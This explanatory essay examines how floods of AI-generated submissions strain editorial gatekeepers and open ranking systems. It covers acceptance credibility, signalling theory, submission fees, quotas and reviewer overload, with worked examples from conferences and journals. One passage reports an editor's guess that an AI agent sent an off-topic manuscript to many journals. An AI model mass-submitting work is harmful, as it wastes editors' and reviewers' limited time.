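# Curated gatekeepers and open filtering under floods of AI-generated content

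## Two ways to filter, and what a flood does to them

People produce far more material than anyone can take in, so every publishing system needs a way to pick out what deserves attention. A *gatekeeper* is a person or institution that decides what to publish before the public sees it. For example, the letters editor of a local paper might receive forty letters in a week and print six, and nobody outside the office reads the other thirty-four. An *open filter* is a system that publishes nearly everything and then sorts it by ranking, votes, reputation or removal. For example, a recipe website might let anyone post and list recipes by the star ratings cooks give them, so that bad recipes stay online but appear far down the list.

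Both arrangements developed when it took effort to make something plausible. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that this effort was a rough filter for scientific papers, since even an unreliable paper took expertise and time to look right. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request, has made such papers easier to produce without making them comparably easier to check. The result is a *flood*, a rise in submissions, caused by easier production, that outpaces the capacity to judge them.

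Few real systems are purely one type. The newspaper with the letters page probably allows comments under its online articles, and the recipe site deletes unrelated adverts. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, lets the public see reviewers' ratings, but its committee still decides which papers get in. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) arranges scientific publishing along a scale. A repository only makes a paper visible, a validation platform adds automated checks, and a journal adds a judgement of importance by people accountable for it. The paper describes the same scale in app stores, from open listing through security scans to the apps that staff pick for the front page.

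### Where the two ideas come from

Research on gatekeepers began with the social psychologist Kurt Lewin's 1943 study of why people eat what they eat, *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, which drew on interviews with 107 housewives in a midwestern American town. Lewin reasoned that families eat most of what reaches the table, so he needed to explain how food gets there. Food travels through channels such as the shop, the garden and the canning jar, but it "does not move by its own impetus". At each stage somebody lets it in or keeps it out. Lewin also noticed that the pressures on a gatekeeper can reverse once something is through. A high price makes a housewife hesitate to buy a piece of meat, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her determined that nobody wastes it.

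The journalism researcher David Manning White (1964) applied the idea to news in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a study first published in 1950. He persuaded the wire editor of a midwestern morning paper, whom he called Mr. Gates, to keep every agency dispatch he rejected during one week of February 1949 and write his reason on each. Mr. Gates used 1,297 column inches out of roughly 12,000, about a tenth. Some of his notes gave reasons of taste or politics ("He's too Red", "Don't care for suicides"), and White called the selection "highly subjective". But Mr. Gates marked stories as unworthy only 423 times, and 640 times he wrote that there was no space or that the story had come in too late for the space left. Notes of the second kind were more likely the later in the evening a dispatch arrived. Because the page was full, he rejected many stories that he thought worth printing.

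The case for filtering after publication came with the web. Clay Shirky (2002), in *Broadcast Institutions, Community Values*, contrasted broadcasters, who "filter, then publish", with online communities, which "publish, then filter". In a passage that the blog post *Broadcasting vs. community* reproduces, he notes that dinner party guests do not submit their remarks to the host for approval, but speak and let the company sort the good from the mediocre afterwards. Google did this for web pages by pooling users' judgements, and the discussion site Slashdot did it by letting readers rate posts. Four months later, in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Recording industry needs collaborative filtering* (2003), Shirky went further and claimed that at large scale light filters after publication work better than paid editors before it. In passages that the publishing commentator Jane Friedman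 quotes, his book *Here Comes Everybody* explains that publishers had to choose in advance because printing and broadcasting were expensive, and that filtering by everyone became "a forced move" once everyone could publish.

That argument assumes that the people who post also read and rate, so the capacity to filter grows along with the material. Shirky had little reason to spell this out in 2003, but a program can post ten thousand recipes without adding anyone to try or rate them.

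### The arithmetic of a flood

Any filter can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is weak or fabricated work that the filter lets through or ranks highly. A *false rejection* is good work that it refuses, removes or buries.

Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 200 of them are good. A gatekeeper that passes 90% of the good items and 5% of the poor ones lets through 180 good items and 40 poor ones, so 82% of what passes is good. If 4,000 more poor items arrive and the gatekeeper's accuracy stays the same, it passes 180 good items and 240 poor ones, so about 43% of what passes is good.

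| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Items submitted | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Good items among them | 200 | 200 |
| Good items that pass (90%) | 180 | 180 |
| Poor items that pass (5%) | 40 | 240 |
| Share of passed items that are good | 82% | 43% |
| Reading time at two hours an item | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses two hours as its working figure for one proper review of a machine-learning paper, and such a paper usually gets three reviews.

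The fall from 82% to 43% follows from a relation between what is submitted and what is accepted. The ratio of good to poor items among those accepted equals the ratio among those submitted, multiplied by how many times likelier a good item is to pass than a poor one. Here the multiplier is 90/5, or 18. Before the flood the submitted ratio is 1 to 4, and 18 × 1/4 gives 4.5 good items for every poor one. Afterwards it is 1 to 24, and 18 × 1/24 gives 0.75. Bichler and Gopal's model contains the same relation. They define the credibility of an endorsement as the genuine share of everything endorsed, N / (N + Z), where N is the number of genuine submissions and Z is the number of poor ones, each weighted by how likely it is to pass compared with a genuine one. If readers see only the badge, that share is also the badge's value to them.

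The gatekeeper could get back to 82% good items among those it accepts by reading better, but it would have to cut its false acceptances from 5% of poor items to about 0.8%, a sixfold improvement, while handling five times as much work. It could instead raise the bar, but it would then refuse more good items. Suppose each item receives a score, and the scores of good and poor items form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original bar passes 90% of good items and 5% of poor ones. Raising the bar until 82% of accepted items are good again would mean refusing about 67 of the 200 good items, up from 20 under the original bar.

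The same 5,000 items affect an open filter differently, because its readers look only at the top of a list, say the first ten entries. The damage depends on how well the ranking separates good items from poor ones. With the bell curves just described, a good item outscores a poor one 98 times out of 100, and the top ten are all good both before and after the flood, because poor items almost never score high enough to reach them. If the scores are rougher, as they would be when based on a handful of early votes, a good item might outscore a poor one only about three times in four. In that case, about eight of the top ten are good before the flood and about four after it.

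So a short list can stay good through a flood that ruins a gatekeeper's accepted pile, provided people read enough of the items to score them soundly. Suppose visitors supply 1,000 readings. Before the flood, that is one for each item. Afterwards, if no item gets a second reading until all have had a first, four items in five get none, and around 160 of the 200 good ones go unread. Some people may also buy votes to get their items into the top ten. If one poor item in 400 has enough bought votes to beat every honest score, the original pool contains two such items and the flooded pool contains twelve, more than enough to fill the list.

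The analysis so far holds the filter's accuracy fixed, but there is some evidence that accuracy also falls. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a model to five years of the conference's first-round ratings, during which reviewed papers rose from 4,833 (for the 2023 meeting) to 40,458 (for 2027). Because nobody can observe a paper's true quality, they count a paper as belonging on the accepted list if it would rank in the top 32% over many independent reviews. By that definition 32% of any pool belongs, so extra weak papers cannot lower the accepted list's quality as they do in the table. The share of the simulated accepted list that belonged still fell, from 67.5% to 58.5%. More than half of the drop came in the last year, and they attribute most of that year's loss to the conference's own setup, which had about three reviews per paper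 instead of nearly four, and four rating levels instead of six. The simulation leaves out what reviewers learn from authors' replies, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings cannot establish whether AI caused the surge.

### What a flood contains

"Poor items" in the example covers things that call for different treatment. A flood may contain fabricated work, such as experiments nobody ran, citations to papers that do not exist, or a review by someone who never bought the product. It may contain valid but unimportant work, such as a correct analysis of a question nobody needed answered. It may also contain good work that people made with AI, or that AI systems made largely alone, and this work belongs among the 200.

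Which checks help depends on the mix of fabricated and trivial submissions. Automated checks can rerun code, trace numbers and look up references, so they can catch a good part of the fabrication, but they can't screen out a valid paper that doesn't matter. If the 4,000 extra items were half fabricated and half valid but trivial, a checker that caught nine in ten of the fabrications would still leave people 200 fabricated items and all 2,000 trivial ones to read. In Bichler and Gopal's model, a tool that judges importance therefore becomes more valuable, relative to one that checks validity, as the ratio of marginal to flawed submissions rises. Ma uses the term "epistemic pollution" for unreliable work that looks like a legitimate contribution, and includes negligent and low-effort papers as well as fraudulent ones.

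AI-made work is not necessarily bad, though some evidence links the two. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) ran an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text, on the abstracts of submissions to ICLR and to NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Papers that were not accepted typically had higher average scores than accepted ones. But the scores of accepted papers were rising too, and a difference in averages is a poor guide to the quality of an individual paper. Suppose AI wrote 60% of the 800 poor items and 30% of the 200 good ones in the original pool of 1,000. A perfectly enforced ban on AI-made work would reject 60 good items and still admit 320 poor ones.

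Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents deployed by 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human papers on rigour and on how well measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance. In a journal that the agents founded, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. In this small sample, the text alone was a weak guide to whether the work was sound.

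### Four measures

A system can do well on one measure during a flood and fail on another, so saying that it withstands the flood requires specifying the measure.

The obvious measure is the quality of what readers see. For a gatekeeper, this is the *credibility of acceptance*, the share of accepted work that deserved acceptance. For an open filter, it is the share of good work among the items readers reach. The share in the whole archive hardly matters, because four thousand junk recipes on page ninety do little harm.

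Reviewers and readers share the work of filtering. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimate the reviewing at 184,000 expert hours, three-quarters of them spent on papers that the conference rejected. Researchers do this reviewing in their own working time. When a filter weakens, readers have to do more of the work. In the example, someone who reads accepted items at two hours each spends about 2.4 hours per good item before the flood and 4.7 after it. With no filter, the figures would be 10 and 50 hours, so even the weakened gatekeeper saves its readers a great deal of time. Ma adds that an author sets out an argument once, while everyone who checks it has to repeat the work of checking.

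A third measure is how much good work the system loses. It is the hardest to see because a gatekeeper's refusals usually leave no public trace, and White needed an editor willing to save his for a week. Work buried on an open site can still be found. In the ICLR simulations of Arbuzov and colleagues, the chance that a paper in the top tenth by quality is rejected rose from 13% in 2023 to 25% in 2027.

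The last measure is how concentrated control is, meaning how many independent decision-makers choose what people see and whether an author rejected in one place can try another. White reports Lewin's view that a gate is governed either by impartial rules or by the judgement of whoever is "in power" there. This also applies to open filters. *When Curation Becomes Creation*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, traces how social platforms moved from showing posts in reverse order of time to ranking them with opaque algorithms, until the companies could determine what each user would see. Anyone may post on such a site, but one company sets the order. Mr. Gates's dislikes shaped the news that reached 30,000 households, but a reader who wanted the stories he had rejected could buy a different paper.

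## The cost of submitting, and what replaces it when it falls

The example above added 4,000 poor items to the pile. Their authors had usually not sent them before because of the work involved. A weak paper took weeks to write and would probably be rejected, so most people who could have sent one did something else. This is *self-screening*: authors hold back weak papers because submitting them is a burden. Nobody counts the papers that people decide not to write, so editors rarely noticed how much they relied on it.

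### How effort carries information

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how the effort a task takes can reveal ability. Suppose an editor cannot see how good a researcher is but can see whether a manuscript is careful and complete, and accepts those that are. Acceptance is worth 100 hours of work to any researcher. A careful manuscript takes a strong researcher 60 hours and a weak one 140, because the weak one has to learn the methods along the way. Only the strong researcher writes it, so the editor can tell them apart without checking the research. If it took each of them 60 hours, both would write one and the editor could not tell them apart.

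Now suppose a writing tool cuts the time both researchers need to a tenth, to 6 hours for the strong one and 14 for the weak one, so that both gain by doing the work. The editor could separate them again by asking for manuscripts eight times as large, which would take 48 hours and 112, but somebody would have to review those manuscripts. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models this problem formally. In the model, as papers take less work to produce, the editor needs ever more ambitious submissions to stop weak researchers imitating strong ones, until checking them would take more reviewer time than any fixed budget provides. The editor then has to treat strong and weak researchers more alike, or exactly alike.

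### What happened when writing became cheap

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in science. They collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. These preprint servers are public archives that post papers after light checks and without peer review. To guess who had used a language model, they compared the wording of each abstract with abstracts from before 2023 and with GPT-3.5 rewrites of them. Authors whose abstracts began to look machine-assisted then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors whose abstracts did not.

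They then scored how complex each paper's writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR meeting showed the same reversal. An editor who took complex prose as a good sign would therefore have tended to favour the wrong papers in the AI-assisted group.

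The complexity score is a crude measure of good writing because it rises with word and sentence length. The detector also misses people who heavily edit a model's output, so careless users may be over-represented among the papers it flags. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and their data end before much stronger models came out.

Their results also give a reason to doubt the old signal. Output rose most for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, by about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Writing evidently used to take extra effort for people who found English hard. In Spence's model, effort signals quality only if it is greater for people with worse work, and this extra effort did not depend on the quality of the research.

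Job applications allow a closer test, because the employer eventually finds out whether the worker did the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. The researchers used a language model to score every proposal from before ChatGPT, and a large sample of later ones, mainly on how closely each addressed the particular job. Workers who had pasted in an earlier proposal got no credit for tailoring. The researchers also used the site's click records to estimate how long each worker spent applying.

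Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job well. Improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was equivalent to bidding about $15 less, and the quality of a proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

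Employers put more weight on a worker's record instead. The amount that a one-standard-deviation better reputation score on the site was worth to them rose from about $28 to about $46. This favors workers who already have a record, but the share of applications from workers with no previous job on the site rose from 13% to 21%. Kusumegi and colleagues expect something similar in science, where editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may judge it by the author's university.

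To estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed proposals from the model. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total economic loss was only about 1%, because employers got weaker workers but paid them less. Journal readers get no similar compensation, since a poor paper takes as long to read as a good one. The simulation is also an extreme case, since the $15 suggests that employers still found proposals somewhat useful in 2024.

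Journal editors report different changes at the first screening. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion, an editor named Xie says conscientious authors now use AI to improve their presentation, so their papers are harder to reject at that stage and more of them go on to associate editors. Another editor, Albert, sees more incoherent papers and rejects them faster, but cannot tell whether AI is the cause.

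In *Ignore the Writing*, an opinion piece that cites no sources, Kostakos (2026) proposes that reviewers stop treating prose as evidence altogether. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief for people to judge and an appendix of any length for machines to check. Reviewers would read less per paper, but a brief takes even less work to produce than a paper, so submissions would probably increase.

### The same problem in email

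Email users faced this problem decades earlier. Suppose a sale earns an advertiser $40. If each advertisement needs a 50-cent stamp, the advertiser breaks even when one recipient in 80 buys. If a million emails cost $20 to send, one buyer in two million is enough to break even. Advertising that almost nobody wants becomes profitable, and the sender has no reason to leave out people who are sure to ignore it.

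One idea was to replace the postage stamp with computing time. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, taking perhaps ten seconds, and the recipient's computer could check the answer at once. An ordinary person would hardly notice, while a spammer with one computer could send only 8,640 messages a day. But a spammer who had hijacked 10,000 computers could still send 86 million messages a day and pay nothing, while a charity with one computer and 100,000 subscribers would need eleven and a half days to send a newsletter. Making the puzzle harder would hurt the charity long before it hurt the spammer.

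Putting the same burden on every author screens submissions well only if it is harder to bear for the people it should keep out. Now that writing takes so little effort, the main burdens journals and conferences can impose are fees, waiting, and limits on the number of attempts.

### Fees and waiting

Many journals charged submission fees before AI. For *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) checked the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers and found that 113 charged authors to submit in July 2026. The median fee was $143. Fees were more common at higher-ranked journals, with 68% of the top fifty charging one compared with 2% of the bottom fifty. Of the 32 journals whose fees could be compared directly with a 2019 list, 23 had raised them.

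In Fourie's model, an author compares each journal with the next one down. Suppose publication in a top journal is worth 100 to the author, and publication in the next journal, which would certainly accept the paper, is worth 60. Trying the top journal first is then worth 4 to an author with a one-in-ten chance there, a tenth of the difference, and 20 to an author with an even chance. A fee of 5 therefore deters the first author but not the second.

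A long wait for a decision can partly replace a fee in deterring weak submissions. If the top journal takes a year to answer, and a year's delay takes 5% off the value of any publication, the long shot's gain shrinks from 4 to 0.8 and the stronger author's from 20 to 16. A slow journal can therefore charge a smaller fee, so a low fee does not mean that a journal has few submissions. But waiting deters authors only because they could have published elsewhere in the meantime. An author at the last journal on their list has no alternative, and someone who spent an afternoon on a paper loses little by leaving it in the queue. Waiting also delays good papers as much as bad ones.

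A fee at one journal may also just move papers to another. If there are five journals to try and half the authors try again after each refusal, a paper that is never accepted is submitted 1.94 times on average. If all the authors keep trying, it is submitted five times. Fourie concludes that a fee saves reviewers work overall only if it leads some authors to give up, try fewer journals, or choose journals that use fewer reports per paper. Nobody has yet tracked where the deterred papers go.

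Even at a single journal, the authors who pay are those who value the attempt most, and they may not have the best papers. In a survey at a computer science conference, half the authors put their chance of acceptance at 70% or more, when the real rate was about 25%. With the values above, an author who believes in a 70% chance values an attempt at 28 and would pay a fee of 15, even though a 25% chance makes the attempt worth only 10.

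The effect of a fee also depends on when it is charged and who is exempt. If authors pay only on acceptance, they can submit a long shot for free. Of the 500 economics journals, 88 offer waivers to authors in low-income countries. Management Science, a business journal, began charging in August 2025 to support its policy on sharing data and code (*Submission Fee FAQ*, 2025). Its authors who cannot pay, for any reason, need only say so (*Submission Fee Waivers*). A waiver for anyone who asks helps honest authors, but it would not slow down someone submitting dozens of machine-written papers. Achim suggests a fee that depends on how ambitious the submission is. In an illustration with two types of researcher, such a fee lets the editor do as well as if quality were visible, provided production costs are low enough.

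### Quotas

A quota limits how many papers each author may submit, so each submission takes a slot that another of the author's papers could have had. Lawford (2026) models this in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. Each author has M candidate papers and K slots, and the papers' values are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Authors can rank their papers without knowing how good each one is in absolute terms, so they submit the best K.

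On average, M random values divide the line from 0 to 1 into M + 1 equal parts. With five candidates, the best paper lies at 5/6 on average and the next at 4/6, so an author with two slots submits papers with a mean value of 0.75. With ten candidates the best two lie at 10/11 and 9/11, and the mean is 0.86. In general it is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

| Candidate papers per author | Sent with no limit | Mean value | Sent with two slots | Mean value |
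|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.93 |

When papers become easier to write and submissions are unlimited, reviewers have more to read at the same average quality. If each author can submit only two, the amount of reading stays constant and the quality improves, because authors choose from more drafts. The extra drafts do not have to be good, because adding a weak one cannot make the best two worse.

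A fee can do even better than a quota if it affects all authors equally. Suppose each author has ten candidate papers and the fee is set so that authors send two on average. They then send every paper worth more than 0.8, and the mean value of the submissions is 0.90, compared with 0.86 under a quota of two. An author with four excellent papers sends all four and an author with none sends none, whereas the quota gives each of them two slots.

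This advantage disappears when some authors feel the fee more than others. Suppose half of them pay from a research grant and send everything above 0.65, while the other half pay out of their own pockets and send only what is above 0.95. They still send two papers each on average, but the mean drops to 0.84, because reviewers are reading the first group's middling papers while some of the second group's very good ones stay at home. Lawford shows that the quota gives at least as high a mean when

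σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1)).

Here σ² is the variance of the authors' cut-offs, and γ is the covariance between an author's cut-off and the general quality of that author's work. γ is positive if the fee deters better authors more, which favors the quota, and negative if it deters weaker authors more, which favors the fee. With ten candidates, two slots and authors of equal general quality, the quota does better once the standard deviation of the cut-offs passes about 0.12. In a simple version of the model, that happens when authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by about 15% of its average. Sensitivity surely differs by much more than that between a professor with a budget and a student without one.

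The fee also has to rise as authors produce more drafts, and eventually it shuts some of them out. Suppose half the authors are one and a half times as sensitive to the fee as the other half. If each author has twelve candidate papers and the average is two submissions per author, the less sensitive half submit every paper with a value above 2/3, which is four papers each. The cut-off for the more sensitive half is 1, the highest value a paper can have, so they submit nothing. The mean value of submitted papers is 0.83, compared with 0.88 under a two-paper quota. With many more drafts, the difference in quality almost disappears, but the more sensitive half remain shut out. They are shut out completely only because papers have a maximum value. Without one, they would occasionally have a paper worth the fee.

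Lawford's model keeps the number of authors fixed, but a quota's effect on a flood depends on how many people are submitting. A two-paper quota would remove 3,600 of the 4,000 extra poor items if 200 people sent 20 each, but none if 4,000 people sent one each. A quota also doesn't favour good authors over bad ones. Someone who fabricates results gets as many slots as anyone else, and may get more by posing as several people.

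### Whether authors can rank their own papers

If authors choose their two papers blindly, the quota still reduces the reading, but the mean stays at 0.50. So the model's main benefit depends on how well authors know their own work.

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tested this at the 2023 meeting of ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Just after the deadline, 1,342 authors with more than one submission ranked their own papers, 2,592 in all. The researchers counted citations over 16 months for the 1,527 papers they could match. Papers that their authors had ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author. Reviewers' scores predicted citations less well. Among accepted papers, the authors' favourites averaged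 27 citations and their least favourites 14, while the papers reviewers scored highest averaged 26 and those they scored lowest 18, a difference that could have been due to chance.

But reviewers often disagreed with the authors. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) reports that for 42.2% of authors, the paper they had ranked last got an initial score at least as high as the one they had ranked first. Either the authors or the reviewers were wrong, and the citations suggest that it was often the reviewers. However, authors may promote their favourite papers more, which could bias the citation counts. Su and colleagues controlled for self-citation and for how early a paper appeared online, but this only partly addresses the problem.

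It is somewhat uncertain whether the result carries over to quotas. These authors ranked papers they already thought worth submitting, most of which they had written themselves before AI could do much of the work. Someone choosing among twenty drafts that a model wrote over a weekend may know little more about them than a reviewer would. I expect the authors who most need a quota to restrain them to rank their papers least accurately, but no study has tested this.

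### Counting papers with several authors

Most quotas count a paper in full against every author. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, points out that a senior researcher who reaches the limit can then block junior colleagues who have hardly submitted anything. If quotas instead divide each paper equally among its authors, someone can add four people who did no work, use only a fifth of a submission each time, and submit five times as many papers.

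Shah's solution uses a model of how people share credit, in which the lead author of a paper with n authors gets 1/H of the credit, where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For five authors H is about 2.28, so the lead author gets 44%. If each paper also uses 1/H of a submission from each author's quota, a lead author who adds four names can submit 2.28 times as many papers but gets 44% of the credit for each, so their total credit does not change. If each submission is instead split equally among the authors' quotas, the lead author can submit five times as many papers and gets 2.2 times the credit.

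The *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* of Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) contain a looser version of this rule. An author can submit two papers a year alone, or nine if every paper has nine authors. Reviewers and editors get double these limits. Under the credit model, padding earns the lead author more, since two solo papers earn 2 units of credit and nine padded ones earn about 3.2. Shah acknowledges that looser versions lose their protection against padding. Each padded paper does count against the added authors' own quotas, so padding is limited to people with willing coauthors.

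### The rules of 2026

TMLR adopted its quota in July 2026, after submissions had tripled in a year. Papers that editors reject without sending to reviewers ("desk rejections") count against it. The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory (JPART) began a one-year trial in the same month. JPART (2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 45 or 50 in late 2023 to 119 in April 2026. Each author may submit four papers in 2026, but loses the fourth if the first three are desk-rejected. From January 2027 the limit is three a year, and an author loses the third if the first two are desk-rejected. Losing a submission this way penalizes careless papers more than careful ones, which a plain quota does not do. The penalty applies to every listed author, so co-authors have a reason to read the paper before it is submitted.

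## Reviewer time, and how overload feeds on itself

Quotas and fees reduce submissions, but people still have to read the ones that remain. At a journal, those people are a few editors and a much larger pool of mostly unpaid reviewers.

### From the editor's desk to a decision

At Organization Science, a leading management journal, a managing editor first checks each new paper for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor then decides whether the paper deserves review and which senior editor should handle it. The senior editor, who knows the subject better, can still reject it before review. Otherwise, reviewers write reports and recommend a decision, and an editor rejects the paper or invites the authors to revise it.

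Editors and reviewers spend most of their time on papers that pass the desk decision. Suppose that decision takes half an hour and a full review takes twelve hours, five from each of two reviewers and two from an editor. If editors reject half of 100 papers at the desk, the desk decisions take 50 hours and the full reviews take 600. Another forty papers, all poor, would take 20 hours if editors rejected all of them at the desk, and 260 if they sent half to reviewers.

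The burden of a flood therefore depends largely on how easily an editor can spot a poor paper. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, describes an easy case at TACL, a computational linguistics journal. The manuscript was 40 pages long, in the wrong format, and unrelated to the journal's subject. He assumes that an AI agent had sent it to a long list of journals. A fluent paper on the right subject takes longer to reject, and a cautious editor may pass it to reviewers.

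### Why authors try long shots

What authors submit also depends on how well they expect reviewers to judge it. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) derived this in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (PLOS Biology) by adapting a model that two economists built for research grants.

In the model, every author has one finished paper and a rough idea of how good it is. One elite journal has places for a fixed share, k, of all papers, and a second journal publishes the rest. Acceptance at the elite journal is worth v to an author, and the burden of submitting there, including the delay in publishing elsewhere, is c. An author submits if v times the chance of acceptance exceeds c. The weakest paper submitted therefore has a c/v chance of acceptance. If v is five times c, that chance is 20%. If v rises to ten times c, because acceptance is worth more or submitting is less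 of a burden, it falls to 10%.

Reviewers give each paper a score equal to its quality plus a random error. The journal accepts everything above a bar, and it puts the bar where the accepted papers exactly fill its places. Together, the authors' rule and the journal's rule determine how many papers arrive. Suppose there are 1,000 papers and 200 places, and authors' errors about their own work are spread as widely as quality itself. The journal then receives roughly these numbers:

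| | Reviewers' errors spread as widely as quality | Reviewers' errors spread twice as widely |
|---|---|---|
| v is 5 times c | 545 papers | 655 papers |
| v is 10 times c | 740 papers | 900 papers |

With the more accurate reviewers, halving the effort of submitting a paper brings in about 195 more submissions for the same 200 places, which lowers the overall acceptance rate from 37% to 27%.

Worse reviewing also attracts more papers. When reviewers make bigger errors, strong papers fail more often. If only the same authors submitted, and the weakest of them still had a chance of c/v, the journal could not fill its places. It therefore has to accept a larger share of submissions, which raises the weakest submitter's chance above c/v and makes submitting worthwhile for authors who had stayed out.

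### The loop

The analysis so far assumes that reviewers' accuracy is fixed. But an editor with more papers must either ask the best reviewers to do more or invite people who know the subject less well, and in both cases reviewers make bigger errors. Bigger errors encourage more submissions that have little chance of acceptance, which use up more reviewers and increase the errors again.

How much this feedback loop adds depends on how quickly reviewing gets worse. In one part of their article, Bergstrom and Gross let the spread of reviewers' errors grow with the square root of the number of papers under review. Halving the cost of trying then takes the journal from about 545 papers to about 765, compared with 740 without the loop. The loop makes the increase about an eighth larger, which is fairly modest. It would matter much more in a field where the supply of good reviewers runs out suddenly.

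In principle, the loop could continue until every author submits every paper. Bergstrom and Gross think this is unlikely under reasonable settings, and say experience so far suggests that peer review has not completely unravelled. In the example, each round adds fewer papers than the one before, so the number of submissions levels off.

The loop can also make a temporary surge last. Suppose a one-off event doubles submissions for a year. Reviewing gets worse during that year, so authors still think long shots have a good chance the next year, and submissions fall only part of the way back. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this as one explanation for why changes in reviewers' behavior after the COVID-19 pandemic have persisted.

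Reviewer overload can happen without AI. The number of published papers has grown by about 5% a year since 1952, faster than the number of university faculty. More of those faculty now work on short contracts and have less time for unpaid service. Reviewers used to get an early look at important work, but preprint servers now give that to everyone. An emailed invitation is also easier to ignore than a manila envelope with a handwritten note.

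The model does not include generative AI, and every author in it has one paper of fixed quality. AI could lower c by reducing the time authors spend reformatting a paper for each journal, though the delay would remain. It could also increase the number of papers while the number of places stays the same, which is closer to what journals report.

### Many journals, one pool of reviewers

A rejected paper usually goes to another journal, where new reviewers start again. In an extreme version of the model, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many equally prestigious journals as they like. Then only authors with the best papers submit, and they keep trying until a journal accepts them. If the weakest of these papers has a one-in-five chance at each journal, it needs five attempts on average, and at one in ten it needs ten. Every submitted paper eventually gets in, so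 all that reviewing serves only to discourage authors of weaker papers from submitting.

Real authors are less sure of their papers' quality, so they can learn something from a rejection. They learn less when reviewers are erratic, so more of them resubmit. In the version of the model with several journals, adding journals improved the quality of the papers that readers saw but gave reviewers more work.

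Journals that share reviewers also have less reason to reject papers at the desk. In the model, a single journal with its own reviewers benefits from desk rejection, as do its authors and readers, as long as its editors judge reasonably well. But suppose ten similar journals share reviewers, and one sends out a doubtful paper that takes ten hours to review. That journal gets all the information from the reviews, but nine of the ten lost hours come out of the reviewing time available to the other journals. Each journal will therefore send out more papers than is best for the group.

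Bergstrom and Gross see some ways to slow the loop. Editors could decide on revised papers themselves without sending them back to reviewers. Journals could pass their reviews of rejected papers to the next journal. Publishers could pay reviewers, which would let them recruit more when submissions rise. Modest payments have sped up reviewing in recent experiments, though some people who review out of duty might decide the fee is too small for their time. Universities could also attach smaller rewards to elite journals, which would lower v, but no institution can do this alone. Bergstrom and Gross are wary of submission fees because they suspect that a journal charging more than its rivals would lose its best authors, who are hurt least by heavy competition elsewhere.

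### When reviewers offer less time

In this model the reviewers become less accurate but still do the work. Achim's model lets reviewers decide how many hours to give. Weak researchers become harder to tell from strong ones when papers take little effort to produce, as the previous section described. The editor can then only vary how thorough the review is, and researchers want thorough review because it establishes their results. To stop weak researchers imitating strong ones, the editor gives strong papers less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers more, so each hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge.

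Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want their time to be useful. They offer hours until the burden of one more outweighs the value they place on what an average hour achieves, so they offer fewer when an average hour achieves less. Suppose verified knowledge grows with the square root of reviewing time, the burden of an extra hour rises in proportion to the hours already given, and poorer sorting cuts the verified knowledge the editor gets from any given amount of time by 10%. Reviewers then offer about 7% fewer hours, and the total fall in verified knowledge is about 13%.

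Achim proves that beyond some level of technology, making research easier to produce can no longer increase either verified knowledge or reviewing time, and may reduce both. This happens even if the number of researchers never grows. The decline may stop once the editor treats all researchers alike, since there is then no sorting left to lose. If the editor could see quality directly, easier production would never reduce either one. Society may still be better off overall, because research takes fewer resources to produce.

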